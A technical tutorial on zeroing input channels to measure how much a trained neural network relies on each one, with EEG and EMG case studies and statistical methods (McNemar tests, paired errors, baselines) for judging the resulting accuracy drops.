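# Zeroing an input channel and measuring the loss of accuracy: what the score says about a neural network

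## How zeroing an input channel measures a network's reliance on it

Zeroing an input channel measures how much a trained neural network depends on that part of its input. An analyst replaces every value in the channel with zero, runs the network without retraining it, and records how much its accuracy drops. A large drop means the network's performance depended heavily on that channel.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of labelled examples; inference means running the finished network on new data with the weights frozen. A classifier is a network that sorts items, such as photographs or short stretches of a recording, into $K$ classes. For each class $k$ it computes a raw score, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add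 up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{m=1}^{K} e^{z_m}}$$

The class with the largest logit also gets the largest probability, and the network predicts that class. Accuracy is the share of items for which the network predicts the true class.

The input to such a network often consists of parallel streams called input channels. A colour photograph has three (red, green and blue), and a satellite image may have a dozen spectral bands. An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, has one channel per electrode. Programmers also use "channel" for the feature maps that a network computes in its hidden layers, but those are not input channels.

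An attribution is a number that expresses how much an input contributes to a network's output or performance. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the word more narrowly to mean splitting a single prediction into one contribution per input feature. The loss of accuracy from zeroing a channel is an attribution in the wider sense, because it measures a change in performance over a whole set of items.

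### Why people want to know which inputs a network uses

A network can reach high accuracy by using a cue unrelated to its task. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from medicine. In one collection of skin photographs, band-aids appeared mostly beside benign lesions, and networks trained to detect melanoma learned to associate band-aids with a harmless diagnosis. Networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays learned to detect which hospital system had made the scan, because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others.

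In recordings from the body, a suspect cue often arrives on separate channels, unlike a band-aid in a picture. Researchers who try to decode imagined speech from EEG commonly check their methods on speech spoken aloud, assuming that both draw on brain activity. Adeika and Osuagwu (2026), in *How large an effect would we have seen?*, tested that assumption on a public dataset in which ten people pronounced four Spanish words. A decoder identified the word 74% of the time from two electrodes near the lips and 42% of the time from the 128 electrodes on the scalp, where guessing gives 25%. Most of the usable signal came from the mouth muscles, and a decoder that depends on those muscles is no use to a paralysed person who cannot move them.

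*Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar problem. In an earlier experiment, people wrote letters in separate boxes, so the horizontal movement of their eyes revealed which letter they were writing. A single signal component that tracked this eye movement was enough to decode handwriting with 85.6% accuracy. When the researchers trained a decoder on the letter L in one position and tested it on the same letter in another, it did no better than chance, although the hand made the same movement.

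In both studies, a decoder given only the suspect signal performed well. This shows what information the signal holds, but not whether a network that receives all the signals uses this one, which is the question zeroing addresses.

### The procedure and its cost

The procedure needs a trained network and a set of held-out data, meaning labelled items that played no part in training.

1. Measure the network's accuracy on the intact held-out items.
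2. In a copy of every item, set all values of channel $j$ to zero and leave the other channels alone.
3. Run the unchanged network on the altered items and measure accuracy again.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.
5. Restore channel $j$ and repeat with the next channel.

Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th of $N$ test items, $y_i$ for its true class, $x_i^{(-j)}$ for the same item with channel $j$ zeroed, and $\hat{y}(\cdot)$ for the network's prediction. The accuracy drop for channel $j$ is then

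$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_i) = y_i\right] \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_i^{(-j)}) = y_i\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If a network gets 90% of the intact items right and 84% with channel $j$ zeroed, $\Delta_j$ is 6 percentage points. A positive drop means that accuracy was lost.

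Two of the steps are easy to get wrong in code. If the analyst forgets to restore a channel, every later score also includes the loss from zeroing that channel. Keeping the network unchanged also requires more than fixing its weights. The analyst has to switch it to inference mode before starting, because some layers behave differently during training. For instance, some normalise each batch with statistics computed from that batch, so the zeros would alter the normalisation as well as the input.

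The same method works with other measures of performance. *EEG2Vision* (2026), which reconstructs pictures from the brain activity of people looking at them, zeroed single electrodes out of 128 and measured how often the right answer ranked first, or in the top five, out of fifty. *Lightweight CNN-Based Anomaly Detection for High Voltage Converter Modulators* (2026) zeroed single channels out of 14 in a fault detector at a particle accelerator, and used a score suited to detection instead of plain accuracy. *Air Quality Downscaling with Station-Guided Pseudo-Supervision* (2026) tested a network that predicts the concentration of fine particles at each point of a map. Because the output is a quantity, not a class, the channel score is the increase in mean absolute error at the points where a measuring station supplies a true value.

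Error rises as performance falls, so the original error must be subtracted from the new error if a positive score is still to mean a loss. Captum, a software library of attribution methods, documents a related procedure that shuffles a feature's values among items instead of zeroing them. Its sample pseudocode subtracts the new error from the original error, which gives a useful feature a negative score. The sign is therefore worth checking before comparing scores from two sources.

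For $C$ channels, the procedure takes $C+1$ passes over the test set, one with intact inputs and one with each channel zeroed. A colour image classifier needs four passes, and the 128-electrode decoder needs 129. Methods that remove small regions of an image need far more computation. Fleuret points out in the lecture slides *Visualizing the processing in the input*, on deep learning, that they need one forward pass for each position of the covering patch, ideally with as many positions as there are pixels. For a single image of 224 by 224 pixels, that means 50,176 forward passes.

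### One item or a whole dataset

The effect of zeroing can also be measured on a single item. The local score is the change in one class's logit,

$$s_j(x) = z_k(x) - z_k(x^{(-j)}),$$

where $k$ is usually the class that the network predicted for the intact item. The accuracy drop is a global score: it summarises a whole dataset in one number.

A channel can have a sizeable local score on every item in the test set and an accuracy drop of exactly zero. Suppose a network with three classes gives an item the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, which softmax converts to probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Zeroing channel $j$ lowers the first logit to 1.2 and leaves the others unchanged, so the local score is 0.8 and the probabilities become about 0.46, 0.38 and 0.15. The first class is still the most probable, so the prediction doesn't change and the item contributes nothing to the accuracy drop.

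"Global" has other meanings in this literature. Pahde and colleagues use it for methods that explain what a network's internal parts represent. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the library of that name, uses "global" for attributions that measure the effect of an input relative to a chosen reference point, even when they concern a single prediction.

### From grey squares to whole channels

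An ablation removes a component to see what it contributed. Allen Newell borrowed the term from biology in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the classic ablation experiment on the inputs of image classifiers. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories was finding the object in a picture or relying on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and, at each position, recorded the probability of the correct class and the most probable label.

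One of their pictures shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The label remained "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but the probability of that class dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, which shows that the network had been using the dog to classify the picture. When the square covered the face but left the ball visible, the label became "tennis ball".

They also recorded the response of one of the network's late feature maps, the one that responded most strongly to the intact image. In a picture of a car, this map responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classification suffered most when the square covered a wheel. In another picture, the strongest map responded to human faces, but the prediction depended on a dog. A strong response inside the network was a poor guide to what the output depended on, which is a good reason to remove parts of the input and look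 at the result.

Zeroing a channel removes one colour, or one sensor, at every place and time, whereas covering part of an image with a grey square removes all the colours at one place. Both use the same arithmetic, and general-purpose software implements them as two settings of one method.

Captum, which Facebook's AI researchers wrote for the programming framework PyTorch, implements the method as FeatureAblation. The user supplies a network and an input, and can also set the baseline, the value that replaces a removed feature, which is zero by default. Kokhlikyan and colleagues describe the baseline as expressing the absence of a feature and warn users to choose it carefully. FeatureAblation runs the network once on the intact input, replaces one feature with the baseline, runs the network again, and subtracts the second output from the first.

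The score depends heavily on what counts as one feature. According to Captum's documentation page *Feature Ablation*, each number in the input is a separate feature by default. A five-second EEG recording with 19 electrodes and 2,500 samples per electrode therefore has 47,500 features, each removed separately. Removing one of an electrode's 2,500 samples will hardly change any output, and the 47,500 tiny differences do not add up to the effect of losing an electrode.

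A feature mask, an array of whole numbers laid over the input, solves this. Positions with the same number form a group, and FeatureAblation replaces the whole group at once. To make each electrode one unit, the user gives all samples of the first electrode the number 0, all samples of the second the number 1, and so on up to 18. The run then takes 20 evaluations. The output still has the shape of the input, with each group's score copied into all its positions, so summing the scores over an electrode's 2,500 samples gives a figure 2,500 times too large.

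Captum's tutorial *Feature Ablation to Inspect ResNet Decisions* computes local scores for groups of pixels that follow the outlines of objects. The photograph contains three bottles and two television monitors. ResNet18, a standard image classifier, labels it "wine bottle" with a probability of 0.12, which is low but the highest among 1,000 classes. FeatureAblation receives the logits, before softmax. Removing the bottles strongly reduces the wine-bottle logit, while removing the monitors raises it a little. For the "monitor" logit, the monitors matter most, and the bottles have a considerable negative score. So even a local score depends on which class is chosen. As a check, the tutorial blacks out the bottles and the outlines and classifies the image again. The label changes to "desktop computer", with "monitor" in fifth place.

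The same tool can compute the accuracy drop if the user gives it a different function to measure. FeatureAblation accepts any function of the input, including one that returns a single number for a whole batch. If that function runs the network on the test set and returns its accuracy, the difference that Captum computes is $\Delta_j$. In this mode, the software can remove only one group at a time, and the mask must be the same for every item.

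### A worked case: brain and muscle signals

*FRFNet* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that recognises hand movements by combining EEG with electromyography (EMG), which records the electrical activity of muscles through the skin. EMG is very informative about a movement in progress, but it deteriorates as muscles tire. The network therefore estimates how degraded the EMG is and adjusts the weight it gives to each signal.

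The data came from 25 healthy right-handed people performing three kinds of grasp (spherical, cylindrical and hook) in equal numbers, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The network received 19 EEG channels and six EMG channels. The recordings had no fatigue labels. Cao and colleagues simulated fatigue by shrinking the EMG signal by a set percentage and adding random noise in proportion, and left the EEG unchanged. FRFNet classified 89.9% of the held-out trials correctly at 10% degradation and 60.0% at 90% degradation.

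They then zeroed each of the 25 channels in turn with the trained weights fixed. They had already centred the signals, so that zero stood for a channel's average level and not for some extreme value. Each EMG channel enters FRFNet twice, once in a version scaled to a standard size and once in a version that keeps its original amplitude, and they zeroed both copies together. Had they zeroed only one, the network would still have received the muscle's signal through the other. (Captum's current code can handle such a case, because the same group number may appear in the masks of several inputs.)

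The accuracy drops below are in percentage points, averaged over the 25 participants.

| Channel | Signal | Drop at 10% EMG degradation | Drop at 90% EMG degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | EEG, left of the midline | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| C1 | EEG, left of the midline | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| C4 | EEG, right of the midline | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ED | EMG, finger extensor in the forearm | 10.5 | 3.0 |
| BB | EMG, biceps | 3.0 | 1.4 |

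When the muscle signals are nearly clean, zeroing the forearm muscle channel ED lowers FRFNet's accuracy two and a half times as much as zeroing the electrode channel C3, but when they are badly degraded, zeroing C3 lowers it more than twice as much as zeroing ED. Which of the two channels is more important to FRFNet therefore depends on the quality of the muscle signals.

The simulated fatigue did not affect the EEG, so C3 carried the same recording, with the same information about the grasp, at 10% and at 90%. Its score still rose by more than half, because the muscle signals were enough to determine the network's answer on fewer trials, and losing C3 therefore mattered more often. An accuracy drop depends on the particular data set as well as the network, and it can change even when the channel and the weights stay the same.

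ED's score fell partly because the network had less accuracy left to lose. FRFNet's accuracy was about 57 points above guessing at 10% degradation and about 27 points above it at 90%. As a share of that margin, ED's score fell from roughly 19% to 11%, while C3's rose from 7% to 26%. C3 still overtakes ED, but ED's decline is less steep than in the raw scores.

It would be hard to infer any of this from the network's internals. Cao and colleagues report the weights FRFNet uses to mix the two kinds of signal, and these barely change. The EEG weight is 0.481 at 10% degradation and peaks at about 0.527. The direction agrees with the zeroing scores, but no one could predict from a shift of less than 0.05 that ED's score would fall by more than two thirds.

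Cao and colleagues also trained a network on the EEG channels alone, and it reached 70.2% accuracy. At 90% degradation, FRFNet had the same 19 EEG channels plus six noisy muscle channels, but reached only 60.0%. The EEG channels held enough information for at least ten more points of accuracy than FRFNet achieved. So the 6.9 points for C3 measure how much FRFNet uses the electrode, which may be much less than the information it carries would allow.

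Cao and colleagues trained separate networks for each participant, and several per participant so that each trial could serve once as test data. The published drops are averages over all these networks, and they measure FRFNet's reliance on C3 only for people whose other trials were in the training data. When the researchers tested FRFNet on people it had not been trained on, accuracy at 10% degradation was 71.6% instead of 89.9%. They did not publish channel scores for that setting, so I would not assume that the ranking carries over.

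Cao and colleagues warn that the scores measure the model's dependence on its input channels and are not direct evidence that a cortical region plays a causal part. They add the same caution about muscles and real fatigue. They do note that the high score for C3 fits what is known about right-hand movement. C3 lies over the left hemisphere, which controls the right hand, and all the participants were right-handed. *EEG2Vision* is less cautious and presents its own zeroing of electrodes as a way to evaluate "the contribution of specific neural sources".

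The warning is justified. Zeroing a channel is an intervention, and it does cause the fall in accuracy, but it changes the numbers entering a network, not the activity of a brain. Sarpong and Commey count confusing attribution with causal analysis among the major sources of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. Scalp electrodes add a further difficulty because they also pick up signals that don't come from the brain tissue beneath them. Adeika and Osuagwu cite recordings from people under temporary muscular paralysis, in whom most of the scalp signal above 20 Hz disappeared, which means that it had come from muscles. The EEG that went into FRFNet included frequencies up to 50 Hz. If tension in the face or scalp differed between grasps and C3 picked it up, zeroing C3 would lower the accuracy just as it does now.

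## What a fall in accuracy counts, and how precisely

An accuracy drop is the difference between two counts of test items. When an analyst zeroes a channel, some items that the network classified correctly become wrong, and some that it classified wrongly become right. Both kinds of change are flips. Call the number of right-to-wrong flips $b$ and the number of wrong-to-right flips $c$. Items that stay right add equally to both accuracies and items that stay wrong add to neither, so they drop out of the subtraction:

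$$\Delta_j = \frac{b - c}{N}$$

### What the formula leaves out

Zeroing a channel can lower the probability of an item's true class without changing the network's prediction, as the earlier example with three classes showed. In a network with two classes, an item whose true class falls from a probability of 0.98 to 0.55 adds nothing to the drop in accuracy, while one whose true class falls from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as one more error.

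Flips therefore come mostly from items on which the network's top two answers were already close. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) measured this in language models compressed by storing their weights with fewer bits. On a multiple-choice exam, the top answer from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 led the runner-up by an average of 0.76 when it was correct and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit compression scheme changed 5.0% of the model's correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones.

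The formula also lets flips in opposite directions cancel. Dutta and colleagues found that compressing a model usually changed its accuracy by no more than two percentage points, while the share of answers that flipped often exceeded 5% and reached 13.6%. Wrong answers became right about as often as right answers became wrong. They explain this by saying that wrong answers change more easily, and that on a question with four options at least a third of the wrong answers that change become correct. Flips cancel in the same way when a channel is zeroed, although zeroing changes the input and not the weights.

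Accuracy doesn't change when the network's prediction for an item moves from one wrong class to another. Dutta and colleagues also leave these changes out of their flip counts, and report that including them would raise the counts by roughly 20 to 40%.

$b$ and $c$ are worth publishing separately, because neither their difference nor their sum is enough. *Instability Floors* (2026), on fairness audits of medical language models, includes a simulation in which a change to the input raised the probability of a given decision by 0.10 in half the cases and lowered it by as much in the other half. A test based on the difference almost never detected the effect. The total number of flips doesn't show their direction, since 40 harmful flips give the same total as 20 harmful and 20 helpful ones.

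### Two channels with the same score

Take a test set of 1,000 items and two channels, A and B, each with an accuracy drop of two points.

| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Right-to-wrong flips | 50 | 25 |
| Wrong-to-right flips | 30 | 5 |
| Accuracy drop (points) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Standard error (points) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 95% interval (points) | 0.3 to 3.7 | 0.9 to 3.1 |
| McNemar statistic | 5.0 | 13.3 |

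The standard error estimates how much the drop would vary if the analyst drew other test sets of the same size from the same source. Each item contributes $+1$, $-1$ or $0$ to the numerator of $\Delta_j$, and the spread of those contributions gives

$$\text{SE}(\Delta_j) = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{(b + c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}.$$

The standard error is $\sqrt{80 - 0.4}/1000$, or 0.89 points, for A and $\sqrt{30 - 0.4}/1000$, or 0.54 points, for B. A's is larger because more of its flips cancel.

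McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, starts from the assumption that zeroing the channel makes no difference to accuracy in the long run. Each flip is then equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the quantity

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A's 80 flips give $400/80 = 5.0$, with a p-value of about 0.025. B's 30 flips give $400/30 = 13.3$, with a p-value of about 0.0003. An imbalance of 20 is quite possible in 80 coin tosses and very unlikely in 30.

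*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from $|b-c|$ before squaring, which lowers the two statistics to 4.5 and 12.0. With few flips, it is better to compute the coin-toss probability exactly, as *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) does when there are fewer than 25.

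In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), two methods attempt the same 20 problems. The second is right on eight that the first gets wrong, and wrong on one that the first gets right. The difference is 35 points, but with so few problems the exact p-value is still 0.04. The uncorrected formula would have given 0.02. Small samples also make the standard error less useful, because the usual 95% interval relies on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against below a few hundred items.

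A small test set can also hide a real drop. If A's flip rates were the true ones, a fresh set of 1,000 items would give a significant result only about 60% of the time. In a simulated comparison of two classifiers, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimates that McNemar's test would detect the difference about a quarter of the time with 500 items and nearly 80% with 2,000. So a non-significant score isn't evidence that the network ignores the channel.

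### Why the comparison has to be paired

Suppose the network gets 90% of the intact items right, and 88% with either channel A or channel B zeroed. Someone who sees only these percentages, and treats them as results from two separate test sets, would compute a standard error of 1.4 points for the drop. The two-point drop would then look inconclusive for both channels, with no difference between A and B.

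That calculation throws away the fact that the network saw the same items twice. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares it with two students who sit different exams: the one with the higher mark may simply have had easier questions. On the same exam, the same gap in marks is stronger evidence. If $R$ is 1 when the network gets an intact item right and 0 otherwise, and $R'$ is the same for the zeroed item, then

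$$\text{Var}(R - R') = \text{Var}(R) + \text{Var}(R') - 2\,\text{Cov}(R, R').$$

The unpaired calculation omits the covariance. An item that is easy with the channel intact is usually easy without it, so the covariance is positive and subtracting it reduces the standard error. The covariance is 0.058 for A and 0.083 for B, which accounts for the whole difference between their standard errors.

Wang also distinguishes noise due to the choice of test items from noise due to a model answering the same question differently each time. An ordinary classifier in inference mode has almost none of the second kind, but this is worth checking because changes in batch size can alter rounding. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which studies how small a decision model can become before its answers change, reruns the uncompressed model with other batch sizes and row orders and counts the answers that flip. The same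 check works before zeroing a channel. The number of answers that flip when the channel is zeroed should clearly exceed the number that flip between two runs of the intact network.

All the formulas above assume that test items are independent, but recordings from the body often violate this assumption. In *Identifying EEG Biomarkers of Depression with Novel Explainable Deep Learning Architectures* (2024), Ellis, Lapera Sancho and colleagues trained networks to distinguish people with major depression from healthy people. They cut recordings from 58 people into 5,690 windows of 30 seconds, starting a new window every 2.5 seconds, so neighbouring windows share 27.5 seconds of signal. A test set with a tenth of the data has hundreds of windows but only about six people. If a channel matters for one of those people, zeroing it may change the predictions for most of that person's windows together.

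The remedy is to treat the person as the unit, for instance by resampling whole people when estimating the error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives examples from language-model tests with groups of related questions, where accounting for the groups more than tripled the standard error.

### Testing many channels at once

The network from the hand-movement study had 25 channels. If none of them mattered, testing each at the 5% level would produce 1.25 false alarms on average. With 128 electrodes, it would produce more than six.

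The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 25 channels, each p-value must be below 0.002. Channel B passes easily, but channel A, which looked significant on its own, fails. The tests are related because every channel's score uses the same intact predictions, but the correction is still valid.

Bonferroni's rule is strict when there are many channels. A common alternative controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the channels that the analyst declares important. In the Benjamini–Hochberg version, the analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most $0.05\,k/m$, where $k$ is its position, and declares the channels up to that position important. Ellis and colleagues apply a false-discovery correction to other comparisons in their study, including 171 correlations between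 pairs of channels in each data split.

The channel with the largest drop among the 128 probably ranks first partly by luck, so its score tends to be too high, and neither correction fixes this. Measuring the drop again on test items not used to choose the channel gives a less biased estimate.

### Different test items and different training runs

So far the network has been fixed. Retraining the same design with another random seed, which sets things like the initial weights and the order of the training data, produces a different network and possibly different channel scores. McNemar's test accounts for variation from the choice of test data but not from the randomness of training, which *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) treats as a separate source.

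Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. When Jordan split the test set in half, the runs in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so most of the high-scoring runs had not produced better networks.

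However, Jordan found much larger real differences between runs when training was unstable or when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. For example, in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a language model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The usual sampling error for their 1,000 test items was 3.4 points either way. Inputs with a zeroed channel also differ from the training data, so accuracy on them may well vary more between seeds than accuracy on intact inputs.

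Networks with equal accuracy can also rely on different inputs. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. They then compared pairs of similarly accurate networks that assigned an item to the same class, using four attribution methods to find which features mattered most to each network. One of these methods was occlusion, which hides parts of the input. On tabular data, changing the initial weights generally produced the least agreement about the top features. On images, the choice of which source to vary made less difference.

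Which variation matters depends on the claim. For a hospital about to use one particular network, the uncertainty that matters comes from the test items. Showing that a type of network relies on a channel takes several training runs, with the drop computed within each run. Subtracting average accuracies gives the right mean drop but not its spread. The spread depends on how the two scores vary together, which *ZeroMAG* (2026) points out cannot be determined from their separate standard deviations. *ZeroMAG* also warns that a standard deviation over seeds is not a confidence interval.

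### Three electrodes and 48 people

In *DEP-TFDualNet*, Lin, Liu and Jiang (2026) tried to recognise depression from EEG recorded by three electrodes on the forehead, with Fpz in the middle and Fp1 and Fp2 on either side. They had one four-second segment from each of 48 people, 22 of them patients. Over five rounds of training and testing, each person was in the test set once, and the full model classified 41 of the 48 correctly. They then removed each electrode in turn.

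| Removed electrode | People classified correctly | Drop in accuracy (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | – | – |
| Fp1 | 39 | 4.17 | −5.25 to 15.58 |
| Fpz | 38 | 6.25 | −4.17 to 18.75 |
| Fp2 | 40 | 2.09 | −8.33 to 12.50 |

Lin and colleagues computed the intervals with a paired bootstrap. They drew 48 people at random, with replacement, from the original 48, kept each person's two predictions together, and recomputed the difference. They repeated this 10,000 times. All three intervals include zero.

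The ranking of the electrodes rests on differences of one person. Differences this small could not have been significant under an exact McNemar test. Even if all the changes in classification go in the same direction, at least six people's classifications must change to bring the p-value below 0.05, and six people out of 48 is 12.5 percentage points. Lin and colleagues accordingly describe the differences as directional rather than as definitive evidence.

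These figures also come from retraining rather than zeroing. Lin and colleagues evaluated each two-electrode version under the same "cross-validation protocol and training configuration as the full model", which means they trained new networks without the missing electrode. The results therefore reflect both how much information the electrode adds for a newly trained network and the randomness of training. When they retrained the full model with five different seeds, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.14 points, as large as the drop for Fp2.

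### Choosing what to measure

With few test items, a measure based on probabilities can detect differences that accuracy misses. Lin and colleagues compared their model with a rival on the same 48 people. Their model was 8.33 points more accurate, but the interval, from −4.17 to 20.83, included zero. They also compared the models' Brier scores. The Brier score here is the mean squared gap between the predicted probability of depression and the truth (1 or 0). The interval for the difference in Brier score excluded zero. For the three electrodes, however, the Brier intervals included zero too.

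The simplest such measure for zeroing is the average fall in the probability of the true class. It counts the item that fell from 0.98 to 0.55, and no single item can contribute more than 1. It is useful when accuracy hardly changes and the analyst wants to know whether the network's answers have become less certain. It is less useful for comparing networks, because one may be more confident than another without being more accurate.

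Most classifiers are trained to minimise cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the true class. The score for a channel is the loss after zeroing minus the loss before. This score is useful when the probabilities themselves will be used, such as to estimate a risk, because the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. But this also means that a few items can dominate the score. Halving a probability from 0.90 to 0.45 adds 0.69 to an item's loss, while a fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 4.6, even though the model almost certainly misclassified that item both before and after zeroing.

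Measuring a model's performance can reveal problems that its outputs alone do not. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) applied a more elaborate attribution method than zeroing to a model that predicts death from health-survey data. They deliberately changed body weight from kilograms to pounds in some of the later data. The attributions for the model's output kept roughly their usual shape, but the attributions for its loss showed that the false weights were causing many errors. This worked only for people who had died; for survivors, the inflated weights made the model more confident in the correct answer.

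Other measures need no labels. *Sirius-Tiamat* uses half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new class probabilities, averaged over items. Applied to zeroing, this would measure how strongly a channel influences the output, regardless of whether the influence helps or harms.

Accuracy is a particularly poor choice when one class is rare. Suppose a fault detector is tested on 980 normal recordings and 20 faulty ones. With all channels intact, it classifies 970 of the normal recordings and 16 of the faulty ones correctly, an accuracy of 98.6%. After the analyst zeroes one channel, the detector labels every recording normal. It is now useless for finding faults, but its accuracy has dropped only 0.6 points, to 98.0%. The 16 lost faults and the 10 corrected false alarms give a McNemar statistic of 1.4, which is far from significant.

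Balanced accuracy is the average of the classes' recalls, where a class's recall is the share of its items that the network gets right. In the example it falls from 89.5% to 50%. It is the better measure when every class matters equally, however rare. It can be noisy, because the recall for faults in the example is based on 20 recordings. It can still hide opposite changes in different classes, so it is worth checking the drop in each class too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a real test set with 891, 270 and 165 items in its three classes. A model that always chose the largest class would score 67% on accuracy but 33% on balanced accuracy.

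Both measures depend on the threshold at which a detector raises an alarm. The area under the precision-recall curve instead summarises the trade-off between precision and recall across all thresholds. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real faults that raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold usually increases recall but reduces precision. The area suits rare faults when the operator has not yet chosen a threshold, which is why *Lightweight CNN-Based Anomaly Detection for High Voltage Converter Modulators* uses it for its channel scores. But it depends only on how the detector ranks the recordings. If zeroing a channel lowered every score by the same amount, the area would not change, even though a detector with a fixed threshold might stop raising alarms.

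### Sign and scale

Ellis and colleagues zeroed each of 19 EEG channels in their test data and reported

$$\frac{\text{accuracy after zeroing} - \text{original accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy}}.$$

This reverses the sign of the accuracy drop, so a negative number means the network relied on the channel. Sorting these scores from highest to lowest as if they were accuracy drops will put the least important channels at the top.

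The division also changes the scale. For one of the three network designs that Ellis and colleagues tested, losing the electrode Cz could reduce accuracy by 25%. That design's average accuracy was 88.6%, and a 25% reduction from there is about 22 percentage points. With two classes, guessing already gives about 50%, so a network that fell from 88.6% to guessing would score about −44%.

Relative scores make the same loss look bigger in a less accurate network. A five-point drop is 5.6% of an accuracy of 90% and 8.3% of an accuracy of 60%. This matters for Ellis and colleagues' data because they trained each design on 50 different splits of the participants, and the first design's accuracy had a standard deviation of almost ten points across those splits. Converting their scores into accuracy drops requires multiplying each score by the original accuracy in its own split and reversing the sign;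 using the average accuracy gives only an approximation. The choice of scale makes little difference for the other two designs, because their accuracy hardly changed when any single channel was zeroed.

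## What the value zero tells the network

A standard neural network has no way to represent a missing input, because every input position must hold a number. When an analyst zeroes a channel, the network processes the zeros as it would real measurements of zero. The accuracy drop therefore depends partly on what a zero normally means in that channel and on whether the training data included similar inputs.

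Some models can accept an input with parts missing. XGBoost, which builds predictors out of many decision trees, accepts blank entries in a table. A transformer, a network that cuts its input into pieces called tokens, can run with some tokens left out. But convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image or a signal, need a value at every position.

### Zero under three kinds of preprocessing

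Most analysts rescale their data before training, and the rescaling determines what zero stands for. For example, a temperature sensor's training data might have an average of 22 °C, a standard deviation of 4 °C and a range from 10 to 34 °C.

| Preprocessing | Number the network receives for a reading $x$ | Reading that becomes zero |
|---|---|---|
| Standardisation | $(x - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$ | 22 °C, the training average |
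| Min-max scaling | $(x - \text{min})/(\text{max} - \text{min})$ | 10 °C, the coldest training reading |
| None | $x$ | 0 °C, colder than any training reading |

If the analyst writes zeros into the raw file before standardising the data, the network receives $(0-22)/4 = -5.5$, a value far outside the training range.

In a photograph stored as raw brightness values, zero in all three colour channels is black, and zero in the red channel alone turns white paper cyan. Many image classifiers first subtract the average colour of the training photographs, so zero in all three channels is a medium grey. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared the two fills by covering more and more small squares of each photograph in random order. Averaged over all levels of covering, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier,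 was 24% with grey squares and 18% with black ones.

### How the baseline changes the score

The effect of the baseline is easiest to see in a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Replacing $x_j$ by a baseline value $b_j$ lowers the output by

$$w_j\,(x_j - b_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of input $j$. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call the zero-baseline version of this score Occlusion-1. They give the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital after ten years as $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums put into two investments. One investor puts \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second. With a baseline of zero, the first investment scores \$105,000 and the second \$10,000.

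Suppose the baseline is instead what a typical investor puts in, \$98,000 in the first investment and \$200 in the second. The first investment then scores $1.05 \times 2{,}000 = \$2{,}100$ and the second $10 \times 800 = \$8{,}000$, which reverses the ranking. Neither ranking is wrong, because the earlier one compares this investor with somebody who invested nothing and the new one compares them with a typical investor.

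In a linear classifier, each class $k$ has its own weight $w_{kj}$ for channel $j$. Changing the baseline from $b_j$ to $b_j'$ adds the same amount, $w_{kj}(b_j' - b_j)$, to the logit of class $k$ for every test item, so the new baseline favours certain classes regardless of what the other channels contain.

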